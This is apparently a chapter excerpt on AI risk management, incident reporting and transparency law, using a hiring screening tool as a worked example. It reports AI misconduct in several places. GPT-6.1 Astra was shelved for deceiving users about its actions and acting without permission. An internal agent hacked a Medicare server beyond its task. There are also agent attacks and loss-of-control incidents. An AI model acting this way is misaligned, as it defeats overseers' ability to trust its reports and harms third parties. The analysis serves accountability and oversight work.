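After applying the controls, the provider compares the residual risk with its criteria, first for each hazard and then for the system as a whole. Between these two comparisons, prEN 18228 places a check that the controls are complete. The table shows why both comparisons are necessary, using the expected number of wrongful rejections in the coming year from three hazards described in earlier sections.

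| Residual risk | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly low scores for people with gaps | 8,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 | 240 |
| Software update that garbles applications from one brand of phone | 0.60 × 110 | 66 |
| Undetected penalty for part-time work | 0.076 × 900 | 68 |
| Total | | 374 |

If management had set a limit of 300 for each hazard and 350 for the total, every hazard would pass and the tool as a whole would fail. The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A carer who returned to work part-time after a two-year gap faces two of the three risks, and one who also has the affected phone faces all three. The provider therefore has to check who appears in more than one row.

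According to VDE, a German association for electrical and information technology, a provider may not place a system on the market if the comparison shows that this risk is unacceptable. The provider also reviews its risk management before the system goes on sale and documents the results.

### Safety cases

A provider could record all this work in a checklist with questions such as "Have you tested the system for bias?" Alternatively, it could write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the screening tool, the stated use might be ranking applications for office jobs at employers that take a second look at low scores. The argument would include claims like these:

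| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly marks down at most 8% of qualified applicants with gaps | 60 errors in 1,000 test applications | Employers receive different kinds of application |
| The second look corrects half of these errors | 100 of 200 planted errors corrected | Recruiters read less carefully once the check is over |
| The overall residual risk is acceptable | The combined estimate and the limit for the total | A hazard is missing from the list |

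The last column is the main difference between the safety case and a checklist. If a hospital bought the tool to select nurses, every box on the checklist would still be ticked, but the safety case would no longer hold because it covers only office jobs. Readers can also see which assumption to challenge.

AI developers have only recently begun to write safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how one team wrote theirs. The team expected to rely on a few big claims but ended up with a few dozen small ones. For each of nine pathways to harm, it used these claims to argue in a couple of pages that the risk was low. Small claims are easier for outsiders to check, but the argument covers only the pathways the team thought of.

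OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new and unexpected complexity.

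The usual objection to safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI's guidelines address this problem. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all affected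 training. The rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a dissenting report protects the public only if its author can disagree without risking their career.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published these guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release because of safety concerns.

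The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more deceptive than they were and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe while they are still inside the company.

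GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, so the decision was closer to a judgement of residual risk. OpenAI's capability thresholds do not explain the decision, since the earlier Astra model had reached the Critical tier for cyber capabilities and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for its release.

Jain explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, so the criterion seems to have been at least partly relative. Such a test stops a developer from releasing something worse than what it already sells. It does not show how much deception OpenAI considers acceptable, or whether the earlier model was within that limit. The public also cannot check whether OpenAI set the criterion before it saw the results. Still, OpenAI stopped a more capable model shortly before its launch despite having a commercial reason to release it, which is good evidence that the tests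 can change a decision.

The two faults also made the model hard to fix with protective measures. For example, OpenAI could have added a prompt asking users to approve risky steps, but a user who gets a false account of what the model has done cannot correct it. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models instead, which fits the order of measures in Article 9.

### Monitoring after release

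Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep collecting and reviewing experience from its use so it can correct problems quickly. Clause 12 of prEN 18228 divides this into collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. VDE adds that the provider follows a documented procedure and uses especially the system's logs.

The screening provider will receive few complaints, so it has to look for errors itself. Suppose that a year after release, a panel rereads a random sample of 400 applications from qualified people with gaps and finds that the tool wrongly marked down 40, or 10%. The new estimate is:

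8,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 400 wrongful rejections a year

The true rate could plausibly be between about 7.5% and 12.5%, so the sample does not prove that the tool exceeds the 8% limit. But the rule requires the provider to show that the tool is below the limit, and the provider can no longer do so. It has to treat the result as a failure and return to the risk controls.

A single incident can also justify reopening the estimate. The provider first checks whether the scenario is in its risk management file. If it is missing, the provider adds it and looks for similar scenarios that may have been missed for the same reason. If the scenario is already there, the provider checks whether the incident fits the estimated frequency and asks why the controls did not prevent it.

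How far one incident should move an estimate depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose the provider expected a server fault that silently discards applications once in ten years, and it happens in the first year. A simple method treats the original estimate as if it came from a number of years of experience:

new yearly rate = (expected events + observed events) / (years of earlier evidence + years observed)

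If the evidence behind the estimate was equivalent to ten years of observation, the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.18 a year (2 / 11). If the estimate was a guess given the weight of only two years, the rate rises to 0.40 (1.2 / 3). This is another reason to record where an estimate came from, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards how much to change it.

### When a company must report an incident

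Reporting rules require companies to share some of this information with the authorities. The four sets of rules below differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
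| Code of Practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
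| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |

The EU definition of a *serious incident*, which CEN-CENELEC reproduce in their draft, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The screening tool could meet the last condition if its penalty for gaps amounted to unlawful discrimination. The provider would then have 15 days to report it.

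California's definition is much narrower and applies only to the most advanced models. A *critical safety incident* is one of four things: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law largely follows California's definitions, so its shorter deadline applies to similarly rare events.

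All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it happened, so a company that monitors its systems poorly gets more time. For the screening tool, the deadlines might never start, because neither the applicants nor the recruiters would notice anything wrong.

Article 73 requires a provider that reports a serious incident to investigate it, assess the risk from it and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The European standards separate reporting from the risk procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, a draft on quality management, has a clause on serious incidents, while prEN 18228 covers re-estimating the risk. If different departments follow the two standards, a company could report an incident on time without updating its risk estimate.

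### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

The agent was asked to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found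 no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
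| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

The first failure was in the controls, which did not stop an agent with a harmless task from reaching outside systems and attacking them. The agent's behaviour resembles the fault OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra, which went ahead without permission. The documents do not show whether OpenAI had listed this scenario beforehand. If OpenAI had assumed that outsiders are at risk only after release, it would have missed that an internal agent with internet access can harm them before then.

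Monitoring failed next, and this caused the longest delay. OpenAI found the breach up to 54 days later, and only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. If live monitoring had flagged the agent's failed attempt on the health institute, OpenAI might have been able to stop the run before the agent reached Medicare.

OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency did not see the email for almost 36 hours, so some of the remaining delay was on the government's side.

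Very probably, no reporting rule required OpenAI to tell Australia. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems on the EU market and incidents in EU countries. California's law was in force, but nobody died or was injured, and the known facts do not match its other triggers. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information and requires the organisation that holds it to report. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

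The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, a report would have been due by 17 August. But it is debatable whether this breach was serious enough and whether the Code covers an internal agent's attack on a server in Australia. Even if the Code applied, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, so it would have been of little use to an Australian agency with a vulnerable server.

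Australia plans to introduce its own duty to report AI breaches. In September, this was one possibility for laws due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). By 10 November it was government policy, as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One suggested offence would apply to a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

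The planned trigger is broader than California's. ABC News reports that companies would have to notify the government of "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, so a report would not require an injury. That suits the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called minor. But it may produce too many reports unless the law defines how serious the behaviour must be. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement about a different episode that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

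A short deadline would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before the record. OpenAI's September guidelines address both delays. According to the guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, and OpenAI should notify affected third parties as soon as possible. Australia's planned standards would similarly require security controls at every stage of development and deployment. To reduce the earlier delay, they would have to specify how quickly a company must detect an agent that leaves its task, including one it has never released.

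## How transparency requirements depend on the risk record

By the time the provider releases the screening tool, its risk management file contains the list of hazards, the dated 8% rule, the test plan and results, the check on the second look and the estimate of the remaining risk. Hardly anyone outside the company will read this file. Regulators, employers, applicants and the public get documents based on it, and some get much more detail than others. The table also includes documents that developers of the most capable models must produce.

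| Recipient | Document | Step of the cycle that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| National authority in the EU | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | All steps, especially risk identification, testing and risk control |
| EU AI Office | Safety and Security Framework; Model Report | Acceptability criteria for the framework; risk estimation, testing and controls for the report |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Risk estimation |
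| Deployer, such as an employer | Instructions for use; logs | Intended purpose and misuse, testing and residual risk; monitoring |
| Affected person, such as an applicant | Notice that the employer uses AI; an explanation on request | Intended purpose; logs of the decision |
| Public | Entry in the EU database of high-risk systems | Intended purpose |
| Public | Published safety framework; transparency report on each new model | Acceptability criteria and controls; testing and residual risk |

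The people who bear the risk get the least detail. Under the AI Act, the employer has to tell the carer with a two-year gap that it uses a high-risk AI system to help decide on her application. If the decision significantly affects her, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. She would not learn from the notice or the explanation how often the tool makes mistakes about people with gaps. She might find this in the EU database, where the provider also has to file the instructions for use, but only if she knew that the database exists and which tool the employer bought.

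### Technical documentation

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the required contents, which include a detailed description of the risk management system, the reasons the performance metrics suit the system, its accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the plan for monitoring after release. The provider must also include its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

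An inspector could use the dates to check that the 8% rule predates the test result, but an omission is much harder to spot. A provider that never thought of employment gaps could complete every heading in Annex IV without mentioning them. The documentation would still be consistent, with a test for each listed hazard and a control for each failed test. To notice the missing hazard, the inspector would need knowledge of hiring that the provider lacked.

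Annex IV also requires a description of the risk management system rather than the whole file. A provider could describe a careful procedure that its staff seldom follow. Authorities can request further documents and logs, but they need a reason to do so.

Small companies may submit simplified documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends the Act's relief for small companies, where appropriate, to firms that have just outgrown that category. Lawmakers also acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A simplified form is reasonable for a short list of hazards, but company size is a poor guide to the length of the list, since a firm with 20 employees can sell a screening tool that scores 80,000 applicants.

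### What the employer needs to know

Article 13 covers the instructions for use. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks (including foreseeable misuse), the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the logs. For the screening tool, the passage on employment gaps might read like this:

> This tool ranks applications for office jobs. We tested it on 1,000 applications from qualified people with gaps in employment, and it scored 6% of them too low. The true rate is probably no higher than 7.2%. We have not shown that the rate for carers alone is below 8%. A second recruiter should reread every application with a low score before you reject it. In our check, recruiters who did this corrected about half of the errors. Without this step, all of the errors will stand. Do not use the tool to choose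 staff for redundancy.

Each sentence depends on an earlier step. The provider can name office jobs because it defined the intended purpose, and can warn about redundancy because it listed foreseeable misuse. The 6% comes from the test. The sentence on carers is based on the assumption that 15 of the 60 errors concerned the roughly 250 carers in the sample, who are too few to show that carers' error rate is within the limit. The figure for corrected errors comes from the 200 applications that the provider planted to check the second look.

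At these rates, an employer that gets 100 qualified applicants with gaps each year should expect about six wrongly low scores. About three of these applicants would lose a fair chance of an interview if recruiters take the second look, and all six would if nobody checks. A manager can use these numbers to judge whether the second look is worth the recruiters' time.

Without the right risk scenario, the provider could have printed an error rate that was accurate but badly misleading. The faulty tool also had a 6% error rate across all qualified applicants, so an employer comparing the two versions' instructions would have seen no difference.

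Article 13 calls for performance figures on particular groups only "when appropriate", so a provider could argue that the overall rate is enough. That argument would be weak if the provider's own risk file listed employment gaps as a hazard, so a provider with a less thorough file could make it more easily.

### Logs

The employer and the provider also need a record of what the tool did in individual cases. Part 1 of CEN's draft standard *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, May 2026) covers only logging, apart from a short clause on technical documentation and instructions for use. CEN plans to publish it in May 2027.

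The draft links logging to the risk procedure. The provider uses the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified to decide how traceable the system's behaviour must be. For example, if any of the harms is irreversible, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

Losing the chance of an interview is arguably irreversible once the employer has hired somebody else. The AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the screening provider's panel rereads a sample of applications a year after release. If the provider kept logs only for the minimum period, the evidence for the earliest cases would be gone by then. Under the draft, the provider would probably need to specify a longer period, but only if it had recognised the loss of an interview as a harm.

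CEN defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. A log that records only what recruiters do would omit a skipped second look. If it also recorded missing checks, the employer could see that its main protective measure had stopped working. The draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log, so a hazard discovered after release should lead to a change in the logs as well as in the risk estimate.

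### Frameworks and model reports

There are two types of document for the most capable AI models. One describes the developer's method for all its models, and the other gives the results for a single model. These are the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice, and the frontier AI framework and the transparency report in California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

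SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. In the framework, a developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, security and risks from internal use. Developers publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. It contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. Developers can include all this in a *system card*, the document on capabilities and safety tests that many already publish with a new model.

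| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who automatically receives the full documents | EU AI Office | Nobody, if the developer redacts them |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and the transparency report |
| What the developer may remove from public versions | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws require it to withhold |

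The European regulator therefore learns more than the Californian one, though the public has a firmer right to published information in California. In a Model Report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would change that. It also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can judge for itself what a score means. A Californian developer only has to publish summaries. If the same rule applied to the screening tool, the provider could summarise its assessment as "We assessed the tool for bias and found the risk acceptable", leaving out the limit, the sample size and the error rate.

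A Californian developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This helps investigators later, but no official approves the redactions beforehand.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and a repeat violation as much as $3 million.

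These duties also depend on timing. The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others, and the California Legislature's definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally, normally every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of California's disclosure rules applied when OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request makes sense because a developer whose risk management procedure covers the model's whole life already has to include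 this period in its risk file.

### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary alternative. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies answer the same questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, manage information security and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

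Twenty organisations took part in the first round, from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to much smaller companies, according to the OECD's own analysis, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). The analysis found that tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside the largest firms.

A common questionnaire makes it easier to see which subjects a company has skipped. But companies answer in their own words and assess themselves. If two screening providers were asked how they evaluate bias, one might give its error rates and the other might describe its commitment to fairness, and both would have answered the question. Twenty participants is also a small number for an international scheme, and companies with poor risk records have little reason to volunteer.

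### Why a vague framework is easy to keep

California lets a developer choose the rules in its own framework, but the law requires the developer to follow them and the state can punish it for breaking them. A California State Assembly analysis describes the result as a "very light-touch approach".

Suppose the screening provider had to publish a framework under a similar law. It could write either of these commitments:

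- The tool will wrongly mark down at most 8% of qualified applicants with employment gaps, and we will show this with 95% confidence before each release.
- We will keep errors affecting different groups of applicants at an appropriate level.

The original tool, with its 15% error rate, breaks the first commitment. Whether it breaks the second depends on how the provider defines "appropriate". The company that writes the more useful framework therefore takes more legal risk.

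Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a framework xAI published in August 2025, which barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the framework named the test and set a numerical limit.

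Anthropic, by contrast, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Outsiders would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic had violated the compliance framework, although the voluntary policy is much more informative about what the company does. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, but the incentive to make few binding commitments in the legal document is clear from the text of the law.

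Like thresholds, safeguards can be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, a developer could promise to monitor its models without stating what share of dangerous actions the monitoring has to catch.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as a dissenting voice, says SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. He has a point about technical details, since a law that specified a particular cyber benchmark in 2025 would by now require a test that the best models pass easily. But lawmakers could require every framework to include a measurable limit, the test for it and the confidence required, while letting developers choose the values. The screening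 provider's first commitment includes all of these.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. For a household with $500,000, a proportionate fine would be 68 cents. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or an order to change its practices than about the fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Californian law had its first public test a month after it took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests.

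The Midas Project alleged that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required special safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

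OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

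The two readings lead to different questions:

| Reading | What triggers the safeguards | What has to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High cyber capability | Whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards in place |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | Whether the model had long-range autonomy |

On the first reading, OpenAI's position looks weak. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on safeguards for internal use would require.

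OpenAI's reading is plausible as a matter of risk. The company argues that a model with strong hacking skills could do serious damage inside the company only if it could also pursue a plan for a long time. But OpenAI lacked a good way to check for that ability. It wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy, and it used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work on a computer's command line. OpenAI was therefore relying on the absence of an ability for which it had not set a threshold. Its 2025 revision of the framework listed long-range autonomy only as a research category, for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests.

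The company also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of evidence as sufficient. If it had applied the more cautious cyber rule to both, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading, unless its proxy tests were strong enough to rule out autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that they were, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

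Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed the claim of ambiguity, writing on X that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Nolan reports that the group also thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

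Ambiguity might protect OpenAI less than it seems. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court could still accept OpenAI's reading, but only by interpreting the text.

It is also uncertain which document served as OpenAI's legally required framework in February. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, as the document that the law requires. If the Preparedness Framework was not that document in February, the original allegation would fail, but OpenAI would then need to show which published framework was.

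California appears to have made no public decision on any of this. In February, the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announces a subpoena in an investigation of incidents involving OpenAI's models, in particular the attack on Hugging Face.

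The wording of OpenAI's note is probably the better evidence on the allegation. The company conceded that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. If its risk record had contained a statement of the two conditions dated before the tests, OpenAI could have published that statement and ended much of the argument.

### A clearer test

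In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, which is easier to check. OpenAI's May framework requires it to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign one of three risk tiers in each category. Forlini reports that the company had published no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. This reply answers part of the criticism, since Astra's Critical cyber rating is at least as informative as a tier. It does not address loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes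 a model evading its developer's control or acting on its own in ways that would be crimes, such as theft, if a person did them.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. It might then have followed its framework but failed to publish a required summary of the results. If it never assigned them, the risk record is incomplete, and changing the system cards could not fix that. A regulator could find out which happened by asking for the dated assessments.

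The attorney general has since sued OpenAI over a related problem. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, an outsider relying on the published cases would have underestimated the frequency of such incidents by a factor of about three.

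### How complete the documents are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured disclosure more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 52%. Companies generally did not set quantitative limits on risk, specify when they would pause development or search systematically for unknown risks. The screening provider needed a quantitative limit for its 8% rule and a systematic search to find the penalty for gaps.

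Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored companies' wider disclosures in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed the criteria between the two years, so the fall does not prove that companies became that much more secretive. The gap between companies in the same year is better evidence about transparency, and IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything the index covers.

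Information on AI agents is even scarcer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. Many agents run on a model that has its own system card, but the card does not cover the tools and permissions the agent's developer added. The same problem would arise if the screening provider built its next version on a general-purpose model and gave employers that model's system card instead of its own test results.

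According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and outside checks of compliance were limited. These studies measure mainly whether a document covers a subject. A provider could get full marks for describing its bias tests even if it tested the wrong group. High scores are therefore weak evidence of safety, but low scores are more informative, because a developer that has done the work can usually describe it with little extra effort.

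### What companies may reasonably withhold

Some secrecy protects the public. If a developer published the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards, attackers would use them. Publishing test questions can contaminate later tests, and the screening provider has a similar reason to keep its planted applications secret. It must also protect the personal data of the people whose applications it used.

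Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different Californian law, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that such data are valuable because they are not public. The argument is strongest for information that would let a competitor copy a product. It is much weaker for test results, since a competitor could not rebuild the screening tool by knowing that it wrongly marks down 6% of qualified applicants with gaps.

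In most cases a developer can publish a result and keep the method confidential. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card does this well in places. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI also reported that on a deliberately difficult test set, only 24.1% of its cyber monitor's alarms about the model's responses were correct. Readers can use these numbers to judge how strong the safeguards were, but not to get past them.

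When publishing even the result would be dangerous, a developer can give it to a regulator in confidence. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach, and California uses it for summaries of risks from internal use. Confidential reporting works only if the regulator receives enough detail to check the developer's conclusions. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The danger of helping attackers can justify removing details from a public report, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from an investigator who can keep them confidential.

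## Management systems, audits and the evidence that they work

The screening provider's procedure depends on people to compare the test result with the 8% rule, arrange for a panel to reread 400 applications a year after release, and refuse to sell the tool if it fails. If the engineer who noticed the penalty for employment gaps leaves, somebody else has to know why it is on the list of hazards. A management system keeps this work going when staff change. The table shows its usual parts.

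| Part | At the screening provider | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The directors commit the company in writing to limiting errors that affect applicants | The sales manager and the lawyer argue about the limit before every release |
| Named responsibilities | One manager answers for the 8% rule, and another can stop a release | Everybody assumes that a colleague has checked |
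| Competence | The testers can calculate an upper bound | A tester passes the tool on 6 errors in 100 cases |
| Internal audit | Someone outside the product team compares the risk management file with what staff do | Staff stop checking the second look, but the file still lists the check |
| Management review | The directors discuss the results every year and pay for repairs | Nobody acts when the panel finds an error rate of 10% |

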